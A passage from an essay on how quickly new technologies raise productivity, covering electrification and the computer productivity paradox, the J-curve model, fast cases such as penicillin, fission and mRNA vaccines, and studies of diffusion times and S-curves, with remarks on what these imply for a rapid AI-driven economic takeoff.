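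Unit drive also doesn't seem to account for the whole surge. Even if every factory had converted during the 1920s and raised its output per hour by 30 percent, the gain would be less than half of the decade's 72 percent rise. Better methods for moving materials also helped, though some of them depended on electricity.

### Solow's remark and the American revival

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David's later paper reports that total factor productivity in the United States, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1929 to 1966 but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989.

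Some economists blamed the slowdown on the statistics, which miss many improvements in quality. David calculates that a generous correction would add 0.6 to 1.1 points a year to growth after 1966. That would still leave a slowdown, and the same errors had probably affected earlier figures. Others thought computers were too small a part of the economy to matter. Daniel Sichel estimated that computer hardware accounted for 0.9 percent of national income and grew by 17 percent a year between 1987 and 1993, while software accounted for 0.7 percent and grew by 15 percent. Multiplying each share by its growth rate and adding the results gives a contribution of about 0.26 points to annual growth. This explains why computers did not raise growth much but leaves the earlier collapse in growth unexplained.

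David thought both explanations were partly right and added a third, that companies had not yet reorganised around computers. Many gave their staff personal computers but kept their mainframes, and often used the personal computers as little more than terminals. They had added equipment without changing how people worked, as factories had with the short shafts of the 1890s. Computers' share of the services provided by American business equipment rose from 0.56 percent in 1979 to 13.8 percent in 1990. By this measure, computerisation in the late 1980s was about as far along as factory electrification had been at the start of the century.

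American output per hour rose by only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, but David reported in January 2000 that growth had quickened since 1997 and was back to around 2 percent. This supported his argument, but the faster growth lasted less than a decade. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, counted slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 developed countries. In Australia, for example, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2 percent in 2005–2021.

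This improvement was too brief to count as a takeoff in an economy's output. Productivity growth held up somewhat better after electrification. From 1929 to 1953, output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 2.1 percent a year, much less than in the 1920s but more than in the two decades before 1919. That period included a depression, a world war and many other inventions, so it is uncertain how much of the growth electricity caused.

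### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) modeled the costly transition to a new technology in a paper also called *The Productivity J-Curve*. To use a general purpose technology, a company has to train its staff, redesign its procedures and develop new products. Official statistics count the wages and equipment used for this work but mostly leave out the knowledge and procedures it produces.

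Suppose a company has 100 employees, each of whom makes one unit of output a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures. Output for sale falls to 90 units a year, while the number of employees stays the same. The redesign took 20 employee-years of work, and the new procedures come into use in the third year. If that investment earns 20 percent a year, output rises to 104 units.

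| Year | Units for sale | Unmeasured investment | Measured productivity | Productivity with the investment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 104 | 0 | 104 | 100 |

Measured productivity drops by 10 percent and then jumps by nearly 16 percent. The last column also counts the new procedures as output in the years when employees created them, and as capital from year 3, when they produce the extra four units. Counted this way, productivity never changes. On a graph, the measured figures form a J-shaped curve, with a dip followed by a longer rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect the error in measured productivity to disappear in the long run, once investment and the stock of unmeasured capital settle into a steady relationship.

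Better statistics would correct the measurement error but wouldn't shorten the delay. Customers would still get 20 fewer units in the first two years, and the company would need five years of higher output to make up for them. If thousands of companies adopted a powerful new technology this way at once, the supply of ordinary goods could fall for some time.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock prices to estimate the missing investment. If a company buys $1 million of computers and investors value the company at $3 million more, they attribute the other $2 million to adjustment costs and the training, software and procedures that went with the computers. With the missing investment related to computer hardware and software included, their estimate of American productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017.

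These figures support the theory less than they seem to. The gap grew by 4.6 percentage points in thirteen years, which adds about 0.3 points a year to growth after 2004. But it had already reached 11.3 percent by 2004, so the adjustment also raises growth before the slowdown. It explains the slowdown only to the extent that it adds more to annual growth after 2004 than before. High stock prices can also reflect market power or investors' optimism, which the method could wrongly count as useful procedures.

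The model also gives no expected length for the dip, so twenty disappointing years could be the bottom of the J-curve or evidence that the technology is not very productive. The version published in 2021 still found that official figures understated productivity at the end of 2017, three decades after Solow's remark.

### Objections to the parallel

Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004) questioned whether electricity was a general purpose technology. If it was, they reasoned, later patents in many industries should cite electrical ones. They took American patents from the 1920s that belonged to publicly traded companies and counted how often patents granted between 1976 and 2002 cited them. Electrical patents were broader and more original than others when they were granted, but they later received fewer citations, from a narrower range of industries. Chemical patents met the criteria for a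 general purpose technology at least as well. Moser and Nicholas concluded that the productivity surge of the 1920s came from scientific progress in general rather than from electricity alone.

Kander, Enflo and Schön (2007), in *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology*, reply that inventors stop citing an idea once everyone knows it. Nobody who designed a machine in 1980 cited a patent for running it on electricity. Moser and Nicholas's sample also begins four decades after Edison's first power stations, so it leaves out the founding inventions. They did not measure productivity either, so citations alone could not show what caused its growth. Petralia (2018) cautiously concludes that either no technology meets the theoretical definition of a general purpose technology or patents are the wrong way to look for one.

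Kander and colleagues tested whether electricity use and output per unit of energy moved together in Swedish industry over several decades. Electricity can make a factory look efficient merely because the losses from burning fuel occur at the power station, so they counted the fuel needed to generate each industry's electricity as part of its energy use. A link remained in machinery and chemicals, which use electricity for many purposes. But their data for those two industries begin in 1936, and energy was a small part of most manufacturers' costs. The result supports the idea that electricity changed how factories worked, but provides little evidence about the timing or size of the American surge.

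A comparison between countries is more damaging to David's account. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, collected data on electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general productivity boost as electric power spread, and gains varied widely by country. If electric motors had needed only time, the other countries should have had surges like the American one. Electricity may have been necessary for the American surge of the 1920s, but something particular to the United States must have mattered too.

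Other critics accept the story about electricity but deny that computers resemble it, because computers spread and became cheaper much faster. David replied in 2000 with two comparisons. He calculated that the capacity of motors driving individual machines, relative to all factory drive, grew by 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914, while the share of computers in business equipment services grew by 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. However, his data for computers end in 1992, and he extrapolated the last five years. From 1979 to 1992, the computer share grew by 31 percent a year.

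His comparison of prices is weaker. Sichel estimated that the price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993. The price of electric power fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, which David considered the same stage of development. It fell by 6.8 percent a year over the following decade, so the two declines are similar only if one compares the technologies at different stages. David's better reply was that the pace of the transition depends mainly on how hard it is to change everything around the new machine, and cheap computers do not make it any easier to reorganise a company.

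Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, also found that electricity spread more widely through the economy than computers did, and that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era. The falling price of computers made them optimistic about growth in the twenty-first century, but growth was slowing again at the time.

David argued that the dynamo's history showed it was too early in 1990 to dismiss the computer, but not that a productivity surge had to follow. He did not use the parallel to make a forecast, and he warned that close numerical matches between the two histories were probably coincidences.

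### How much three cases can show about a typical delay

As with the solar cell, the length of the delay depends on the starting date. The productivity surge that began around 1919 came 38 years after Edison's power stations, but only 15 years after 1904, by which time most engineers expected unit drive to become standard for large tools. The American revival of about 1997 came 27 years after the first microprocessors, but David also describes computers as having developed over forty years by 2000, which would make the delay 37 years. Steam's contribution to growth peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent.

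An average of three such delays would mean very little. Even if half of all general purpose technologies paid off within a few years, a random sample of three would all be slow one time in eight. Historians also did not choose these three at random. They chose famous technologies with a puzzle to explain, and a technology that raised productivity immediately would not have needed an explanation like David's.

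The causes of delay are a better guide than its length, because one can check whether they apply to a new invention. Electric motors spread slowly because factories kept their existing buildings and machine tools until they wore out. Personal computers fitted on existing desks, so the delay came mainly from the time companies took to change how they worked. An AI system that runs on computers a company already owns would not need new buildings, but the company could still take time to change how it works. A self-replicating factory would be built new, with no old shafts to replace. Its builders would still need sites, power, materials and a working design, and they could not confirm that the design worked until they had run a factory built to it.

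## Laboratory discoveries that became industries quickly

Doctors used X-rays within weeks of their discovery, and penicillin reached American pharmacies about four years after the first Oxford patient received it. Such cases are the best historical support for the idea that a single invention can change an industry quickly. They avoided many of the delays that slowed the adoption of electric motors, usually because the necessary equipment already existed or because a government was willing to spend heavily to speed up the work.

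Accounts of such cases often fail to distinguish early use, a working industry and a change in economic growth. A new drug can help its first patient years before anyone can supply it in quantity, and a large new industry can still be too small to affect national growth. The table gives dates for each step. The penicillin and fission dates come mainly from the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* and the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*.

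| Case | Enabling discovery | Laboratory demonstration | First practical use | Mass production | Large-scale effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1870s (discharge tubes) | November 1895 | January 1896 | 1896 (tubes on sale) | 1920s (routine hospital use) |
| Haber–Bosch ammonia | 1904–1908 (measurements of the reaction) | July 1909 | September 1913 | September 1913 | after 1950 (world farming) |
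| Fission: bomb | December 1938 | December 1942 (chain reaction) | August 1945 | around 1950 | 1945 (military) |
| Fission: electricity | December 1938 | December 1942 (chain reaction) | June 1954 | 1970s | 1980s |
| Penicillin | September 1928 | May 1940 (mice) | February 1941 | March 1944 | 1944–1945 |
| Transistor | 1940 (junctions in silicon) | December 1947 | 1952 | late 1950s; chips in the 1960s | late 1990s (productivity) |
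| Recombinant DNA | 1970 (enzymes that cut DNA) | 1973 | October 1982 (insulin) | 1980s | 1990s (most new insulin) |
| CRISPR therapy | 1987 (repeated DNA in bacteria) | June 2012 | November 2023 (approval) | not yet | not yet |
| mRNA vaccines | 1990 (injected mRNA works in mice) | 1993 (immune response in mice) | December 2020 | 2021 | 2021 |

### X-rays and borrowed equipment

Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist in Würzburg, noticed X-rays in November 1895 while passing electricity through a glass tube that contained very little air. He announced them at the end of December. Physics laboratories across Europe and America already had such tubes, the coils that powered them, and photographic plates to record the image, so their physicists could repeat the experiment after reading the announcement. In January 1896 doctors began using X-rays to photograph bones and look for needles in people's hands.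 Even a blurred picture helped surgeons, who otherwise had to cut into the hand to find a needle.

A dependable X-ray industry took longer. Manufacturers were selling X-ray tubes within the year, but the gas pressure inside them drifted, so the results varied. William Coolidge of General Electric built a much steadier tube in 1913, and X-rays became a routine part of hospital care over roughly the next decade. X-rays spread this quickly partly because people took risks that no regulator would accept today. Nobody had tested X-rays for safety, and many early operators suffered burns and some died of cancer.

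### Penicillin's slow decade and fast one

On 3 September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, came back from holiday and found that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a dish. He named the active substance penicillin, but his assistants could not purify it because it broke down easily. His 1929 paper mentioned medical treatment only in passing. For some years laboratories used penicillin mainly to separate one kind of bacteria from another. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) adds that researchers had largely given up on drugs against bacterial infections until the sulfa drugs succeeded in the mid-1930s.

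Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began serious work on penicillin at Oxford in 1939. In May 1940 their team infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By morning only the four treated mice were alive. If the drug had done nothing and any four mice had been equally likely to die, the chance that the four untreated mice would be the ones to die was 1 in 70. Gaynes puts this experiment in 1939, but the American Chemical Society dates it to 1940, which fits the team's publication that August. On 12 February 1941 Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection, became the first patient to receive the Oxford drug. He improved within days, then died when the supply ran out.

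The team needed up to 500 litres of mould fluid each week and was growing the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns. British chemical companies were busy with the war, so Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States for help that summer. According to the Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin*, a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, started work the day after they arrived. The laboratory specialised in fermentation and was looking for uses for corn-steep liquor, a by-product of processing maize. Adding the liquor to the mould's food raised the yield tenfold. A mould from a cantaloupe in a Peoria market then produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's.

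Staff at Peoria also looked for moulds that would produce penicillin throughout a deep tank rather than only on the surface of a liquid, because a shallow pan's output depends on its area, while a tank's depends on its volume. Pfizer, a chemical firm in Brooklyn, already knew how to run such tanks. The American Chemical Society's *Pfizer's work on penicillin for World War II* (2008) traces this knowledge to a pilot plant of 1919, where Pfizer used another mould to make citric acid. The company bought an old ice factory for its refrigeration equipment, installed fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks, and opened the new plant on 1 March 1944. It was soon making more penicillin in a month than it had in all of 1943.

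In 1943 the War Production Board, which controlled American industrial supplies, took charge of penicillin. It investigated more than 175 companies, chose 21, gave them priority for building materials and decided where every dose went. Some firms had feared that chemists would learn to synthesise penicillin cheaply and make fermentation plants worthless, but wartime demand made that risk easier to accept.

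American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944, and passed 6,800 billion in 1945. By 1949 it was 133,229 billion, so on average production had doubled about every six months for six years. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than ten cents. (Gaynes writes that stocks met the Allied forces' needs by September 1943, which is hard to square with a year's output only about 1 percent as large as the next year's.)

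Some of the lost decade was probably avoidable. Pfizer was already making citric acid from mould when Fleming made his discovery, and his paper misreported which liquids would dissolve penicillin, which made it harder for others to extract. A Dutch yeast company gives a rough idea of what a competent firm could have done. It began work in secret in 1943, under German occupation, and its director later said that Fleming's 1929 paper was the only publication it had. By the summer of 1944 it was growing a productive mould in milk bottles. A smuggled Swiss article on the Allied results then helped its chemists isolate the drug, which the company began selling in January 1946. But by 1943 there was good reason to think the effort would succeed. Fleming's contemporaries had no such assurance, and that may have held them back as much as the chemistry did.

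### Fission from 1934 to the power station

Physicists produced fission four years before they recognised it. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) describes how Enrico Fermi split uranium nuclei in 1934 by bombarding them with neutrons, but was unsure what he had made. Many scientists thought it was a new, heavier element. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the much lighter fragments of the split nuclei in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated how much energy the split released.

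A splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission led to two more, about 80 rounds would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235, and in a bomb these would take about a millionth of a second. Getting the uranium-235 was far slower. A uranium bomb needs this form, but it makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and chemists cannot separate it because it reacts just like the rest. In 1940 a single spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. At that rate, collecting ten kilograms in a year would have taken 270 million spectrometers. The pace of the whole project therefore depended on how fast people could build factories to supply uranium-235.

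For almost three years after the discovery of nuclear fission, the United States spent little on researching it. The government made its first payment, of $6,000, in February 1940, and experts who reviewed the subject in May and July 1941 thought a bomb was unlikely in the near future. That July a British group, the MAUD Committee, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormously powerful bomb, which could be ready in about two years. American scientists broadly confirmed this, and President Roosevelt approved the work in January 1942, six weeks after the country entered the war.

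Nobody knew how best to produce the material, so in May 1942 the project's scientific leaders recommended pursuing four methods at once: three ways of separating uranium, and a reactor that would make plutonium, another material for bombs. The project dropped the centrifuge, one of the separation methods, in November because parts kept breaking. On 1 December General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building plutonium production facilities. Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day.

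Gosling writes that the Manhattan Project eliminated pilot plants, although the Department of Energy lists a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Engineers settled the designs of full-scale factories before the research was finished, which led to breakdowns and constant repairs. Scientists tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment. By the end of the war the project had cost about $2.2 billion, or roughly 1 percent of one year's American output.

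Discovering fission gave Germany no lasting advantage. Gosling judges that German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

Nuclear electricity came much later. In August 1947, workers broke ground for the first reactor intended only for peaceful research, but over the next few years the American government put far more into new weapons plants. An experimental reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs in December 1951, and a small Soviet station at Obninsk began supplying a grid in June 1954. Nuclear stations could use ordinary turbines and power lines, so customers did not have to change anything. But while an army at war had wanted the bomb at almost any price, power companies could already make identical electricity by burning coal and had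 no reason to pay more for electricity from uranium. They did not order nuclear stations in large numbers until the second half of the 1960s, and nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at about 17 percent in the 1990s.

### What a crash programme can speed up

The Manhattan Project and the wartime penicillin effort were crash programmes, in which a government or company spends heavily to finish sooner. One way to save time is to test several methods at once. Suppose a project has four possible methods, each with a 30 percent chance of working and each needing two years to test. Testing them one after another could take eight years, but testing them all together takes two. If the methods' chances of working are independent, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one works.

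Most of the development money goes on methods that fail or turn out to be unnecessary. During the Second World War, British and American chemists made a large effort to synthesise penicillin, but nobody managed it until 1957, and manufacturers still make it by growing the mould. Early decisions to reject a method can also be wrong. In 1940 the American government's uranium committee decided that separating uranium by liquid thermal diffusion was not worth pursuing, but the Manhattan Project later built a plant for it at Oak Ridge.

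The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 are a more recent example. They carry genetic instructions that cells use to make one of the virus's proteins, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March. Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech on 2 December. Governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the companies expanded their factories during the trials. Pfizer and BioNTech made about three billion doses in 2021.

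Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine trial was quick partly because so many people were catching the disease. The companies enrolled about 43,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. The final analysis included 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, so the vaccine prevented about 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent, of cases. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have taken about ten times as long to collect that many cases.

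Crash programmes start after a small experiment has shown roughly what to build. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that Fermi's uranium nuclei might have broken into several large pieces, but other scientists ignored the idea. More money in 1935 might have helped chemists identify the fragments sooner, but no government would have funded a bomb project to do it. The vaccine makers also relied on earlier work. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter RNA so that it caused less inflammation, and other researchers had developed the tiny fat particles that carry it into cells.

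### Replacing a product people already buy

An invention can become an industry without a crisis if it can replace something people already buy. Farmers and explosives makers were already using nitrogen compounds, including nitrate mined in Chile, when the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a new way to make one such compound, ammonia, in July 1909. His apparatus combined nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high pressure and produced about half a cup of liquid ammonia an hour. The chemical company BASF had already agreed to develop the process, and it opened a factory at Oppau four years after the demonstration.

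Scaling up Haber's ammonia process was the hard part. His catalyst was osmium, one of the rarest metals, so BASF's chemists ran thousands of tests before settling on a form of iron. Hot hydrogen at high pressure also seeped into the steel reactors and made them brittle until they burst. Carl Bosch, who led the engineering, lined the steel with soft iron and drilled small holes through the outer wall to release hydrogen that seeped through the lining. BASF didn't have to find customers or teach them how to use ammonia, and when the First World War cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, the government became an eager buyer.

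Insulin from bacteria had a similar advantage. Diabetics were already injecting insulin from pigs and cattle, and Eli Lilly, which sold it, also made and sold the new version. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues joined pieces of DNA from different sources and had bacteria copy the result, a technique called recombinant DNA. Scientists agreed to postpone some experiments in 1974 while they discussed the risks. In 1978 researchers at the new company Genentech and the City of Hope hospital got bacteria to produce human insulin. American regulators approved the product in October 1982, nine years after the first work on joined DNA. Their review took only about five months, so the review itself explains little of the delay.

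Laboratories took up CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, much faster than medicine did. Researchers described it as a programmable tool in June 2012 and had edited human cells with it by January 2013. Biologists could adopt it almost as easily as physicists had taken up X-rays, because their laboratories already had the cells and most of the equipment. The first approved treatment, for two inherited blood disorders, came in Britain in November 2023. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, a specialised facility edits them, and the patient has chemotherapy before getting them back. To show that this worked for sickle-cell disease, researchers had to follow patients long enough to see whether they went at least a year without a severe attack of pain. Each patient also needs a separate batch of cells, and the American list price was $2.2 million. Medical CRISPR still has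 no method of mass production comparable to the deep tanks used for penicillin.

The transistor, an electronic switch and amplifier that Bell Laboratories demonstrated in December 1947, could do much the same work as a vacuum tube with less power and space. But it was expensive and unreliable at first, and engineers had to redesign circuits around it. Makers of hearing aids adopted it in 1952–1953 because their customers would pay more for a device with smaller batteries. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit, with several components on one piece of semiconductor, in September 1958. Commercial versions followed in 1961 but cost far more than separate transistors. For the first few years, the American armed forces and space programme bought most of them because missiles and spacecraft had to be light and reliable. These orders paid for the experience that later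 allowed manufacturers to make chips cheap enough for other buyers.

### How far each case went

Penicillin production in the United States rose more than 6,000-fold in the six years to 1949, yet the industry remained small relative to the economy. At ten cents per 100,000 units, the penicillin made in 1949 was worth at most $133 million, or about 0.05 percent of national output. At the 1943 price, the same quantity would have been worth about $27 billion, nearly a tenth of national output. That figure exaggerates the gain because hardly anyone would have bought penicillin at that price, much as the social saving exaggerated the gain for British rail passengers. National output also leaves out most of penicillin's benefit, which was keeping people alive.

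X-rays, ammonia, transistors, insulin, nuclear electricity and mRNA vaccines all became industries, though X-rays and nuclear electricity took much longer than their first demonstrations suggested. The atomic bomb led to large factories, but only one customer could buy what they made. CRISPR therapy is still in early use.

It is harder to say whether any of them changed the growth of a whole economy. The vaccines may have affected output fastest, by helping people return to work and travel in 2021, but they mainly helped economies recover what they had lost. Vaclav Smil estimated that by the end of the twentieth century about two fifths of the world's people depended on synthetic ammonia for food. Most of the increase in its use came after 1950, however, as farmers planted new crop varieties that could use more fertiliser. The transistor is the most likely of them to have raised measured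 growth, through computers. But the American productivity revival of about 1997 came fifty years after the first transistor and also needed integrated circuits, microprocessors, software and reorganised companies.

None of these inventions raised the long-run growth of a large economy within ten years of its first demonstration. Some of the four links in the takeoff argument did hold. Several inventions were large advances that spread quickly once production began, and for a few, most of the complementary investment was already in place. But the industries they created either stayed small or took decades to become large. These inventions are weak evidence against a rapid takeoff from machines that can build more machines, because penicillin and ammonia did not help build the factories that produced them.

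### Fast cases are easy to remember

These cases are well known largely because they were fast, so they cannot show how often a discovery quickly becomes an industry. In 1986 two physicists at IBM in Zurich discovered ceramics that carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier materials. Laboratories around the world repeated the result within months, much as they had with X-rays, and the discoverers won a Nobel Prize the next year. But the ceramics are brittle and hard to make into wire, and the industry built on them is still small forty years later.

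Government money does not guarantee speed either. In January 1950 President Truman ordered faster work on a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei, and the United States tested one in November 1952. More than seventy years later, no fusion power station supplies a grid. In 1944 Congress authorised new laboratories as part of a programme to make liquid fuels from coal and oil shale. German factories had already made fuel from coal on a large scale, but petroleum was cheaper, and the American government closed its demonstration plants in the 1950s.

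The famous cases also look faster when measured from a later starting point. Gosling traces the atomic bomb back to 1919, when Ernest Rutherford first changed one element into another, so its development took 26 years. It took less than seven years from the discovery of fission, and only three and a half from Roosevelt's approval. The Covid-19 vaccines took eleven months from the sequencing of the virus's genome, but thirty years from the first mRNA injections in mice. The shorter figures are still useful because they measure how quickly people can act once they know what to build.

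The table shows that a convincing laboratory demonstration can lead to an industry within about five years when producers already have most of the skills and buyers are waiting. Such cases could still be unusual. If only one important discovery in fifty developed this quickly, a century with 500 of them would still have produced ten fast cases, enough to fill the table.

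## Samples that measure the years from invention to widespread use

Researchers have measured how long important inventions usually take to spread by applying the same definitions to every technology in a sample. Their results for the time from laboratory invention to widespread use mostly fall between two and five decades. However, most of these samples contain only successes, and several mix old products whose sales had peaked with new ones whose sales were still growing.

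### Thirteen energy and consumer technologies

Gross and colleagues measured the years from the first laboratory test, anywhere in the world, to when the number of units in use (or generating capacity, for power stations) reached 20 percent of its peak in an important early market. The median for their 13 technologies was 32 years. The median time from invention to market and the median time from market to widespread use were both 18 years.

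| Technology and market | Invention | First sale or grid supply | 20% of peak | Years in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machine, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LED light, UK | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | over 24 |
| Video recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery, world | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
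| Compact fluorescent bulb, UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The four ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years to go from invention to widespread use, against 27 for the other nine products. Power stations last for decades, so their owners replace them slowly, and engineers need time to build larger units. Regulation also contributed to the delay, because European rules restricted the use of gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. Once the restriction ended and Britain opened its electricity market to competition, the new gas turbines reached the 20 percent mark in five years.

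The median time from invention to widespread use was 27 years for products that replaced something similar and 35.5 years for products that created a new market. This fits the idea that a new market needs more complementary investment, but only four products in the sample created one. Of these, cash machines and video recorders spread faster than the car and the cathode-ray television. The two slower products were also the oldest technologies in the sample, so their age could explain the difference just as well.

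Gross and colleagues were surprised that the car took 69 years to reach widespread use, since Americans adopted cars quickly in the early twentieth century. The threshold was a fifth of the peak of 258 million household vehicles in 2014, or about 52 million. Population growth raised that threshold, because the American population roughly doubled between the 1950s and 2014. There were about 0.81 vehicles per person in 2014, and the United States reached a fifth of that, 0.16, in about 1925, so the car took 40 years when counted per person.

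Many of the other technologies had not peaked when Gross and colleagues collected their data, so they used the latest figure as the peak. This makes the lag look too short, by an amount that depends on how fast the product was growing near the threshold:

years to add = ln(true peak ÷ assumed peak) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

If the true peak is twice the assumed one, a product growing at 25 percent a year crosses the threshold three years later, while one growing at 3 percent crosses it 23 years later. Germany's solar capacity has more than doubled since the study, but it was growing so fast at the time that the date it crossed the threshold moves only from 2009 to 2011.

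LED lights made up 0.6 percent of the bulbs in British homes in 2016, and Gross and colleagues say that they had not reached widespread use. The medians still include them at 24 years, which is only a minimum. The overall median remains 32 years if LEDs passed the threshold by 2024, and rises to at most 39 if they took longer.

None of the 13 technologies went from invention to widespread use in less than 20 years. That is some evidence against very fast change, but the sample is small. If a fifth of all successful technologies took less than 20 years, a random sample of 13 would still include none of them about one time in 18.

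### From the first sale to the sales takeoff

Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus studied an earlier milestone, the takeoff in a product's sales, in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*. Their sample was 30 consumer and industrial products first sold in the United States between 1849 and 1984. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, cite the study as finding that products took an average of 30 years to go from invention to commercialisation and another 14 to reach the sales takeoff.

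Bayus and colleagues later published dates for the same 30 products, and these do give an average of 14 years from commercialisation to takeoff. The median is only 10 years, because a few very slow products raise the average. Compact disc players took off after two years and electric blankets after 37. The list has no invention dates, so it can't be used to check the figure of 30 years from invention to commercialisation. Kohli and colleagues found a mean of only 8.3 years between invention and launch for 32 household products, but they counted from the last patent before launch, when most of the inventing was over.

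Golder and Tellis found that falling prices bring forward a new product's takeoff. Agarwal and Bayus found that the arrival of new firms predicts takeoff better than any other factor they tested, including price. They reason that competitors improve the primitive first versions until many more people want one. Agarwal goes further in *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, calling price itself "unimportant" as a cause.

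Bayus and colleagues estimated the effects of prices and new firms together because each affects the other. In the average market, 30 percent of the firms in a given year were new. Their estimates imply that raising this share by five percentage points roughly doubles the chance that sales take off in any given year. Price had little direct effect, but rapidly falling prices made a market less attractive to new firms, so overall they were associated with later takeoffs.

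This result calls for caution for two reasons. Firms may enter because they can see that a takeoff is coming, in which case their entry predicts it without causing it. The way entry is measured may also inflate the result. Every firm is new in a market's first year, and if the average entry rate includes that year, it is half of the period averaged for a market that took off in two years but very little of it for one that took 37. Markets that took off quickly would then show high entry rates even if entry had no effect. But if competition does matter this much, an inventor who keeps a breakthrough secret or refuses to license it could slow the whole industry's growth.

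### The S-shaped curve

The spread of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. Few people buy it at first, then sales grow quickly, and they slow down when most of the people who want it have it. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

*f*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)</sup>)

Here *f* is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology by year *t*, *t*₀ is the year when half of them have it, and *r* sets the speed of adoption. The curve follows from assuming that new adoptions are proportional both to the number of users, who spread the word, and to the number of people still without the technology. An S-curve can also arise without word of mouth, if the price falls steadily and buyers differ in how much they will pay.

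To find how long the main part of the curve takes, divide the share of users by the share of non-users. This ratio is 1 to 9 when 10 percent have adopted and 9 to 1 when 90 percent have, so it has to grow by a factor of 81. On a logistic curve it grows at a constant rate *r*, which gives

time from 10 to 90 percent = ln(81) ÷ *r* ≈ 4.4 ÷ *r*

Suppose the number of users grows by 25 percent a year while it is still small. Then *r* is ln(1.25), or 0.223, and the technology takes 19.7 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. If the number of users doubled every year early on, it would take 6.3 years.

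The same technology takes even longer to go from 0.1 percent to 10 percent adoption. The ratio of users to non-users has to grow by a factor of 111, which takes 21 years at this speed. An observer who first notices the technology when one person in ten has it may think it appeared suddenly, although its underlying growth rate never rose.

Marketing researchers often use the Bass model, in which some people buy a product on their own initiative and others copy earlier buyers. For the average product that Kohli and colleagues studied, 0.8 percent of the eventual buyers who did not yet own it bought it each year on their own initiative. Imitation added 28 percent times the share of eventual buyers who already owned it, so once half of them did, about 15 percent of the rest bought it each year.

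S-curve models of adoption describe the past well but are unreliable for forecasting early in a product's life. While few people have a technology, its growth is almost exactly exponential whether it will end up in 5 percent of homes or in all of them, so early sales are little help in predicting where adoption will level off.

Large energy systems also depart from the logistic curve. Kramer and Haigh (2009), whom Gross and colleagues cite, found that new energy sources grew by about 25 percent a year for decades. Once a source supplied about 1 percent of the world's energy, its growth became linear, with a similar amount added each year. A logistic curve leading to a large share of world energy would still be nearly exponential at that point. The change from one main energy source to another has taken much longer than 20 years. Bento and Wilson cite an estimate of 80 to 130 years for the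 worldwide rise from 10 to 90 percent, or an *r* between 0.03 and 0.06.

### The years before the curve rises

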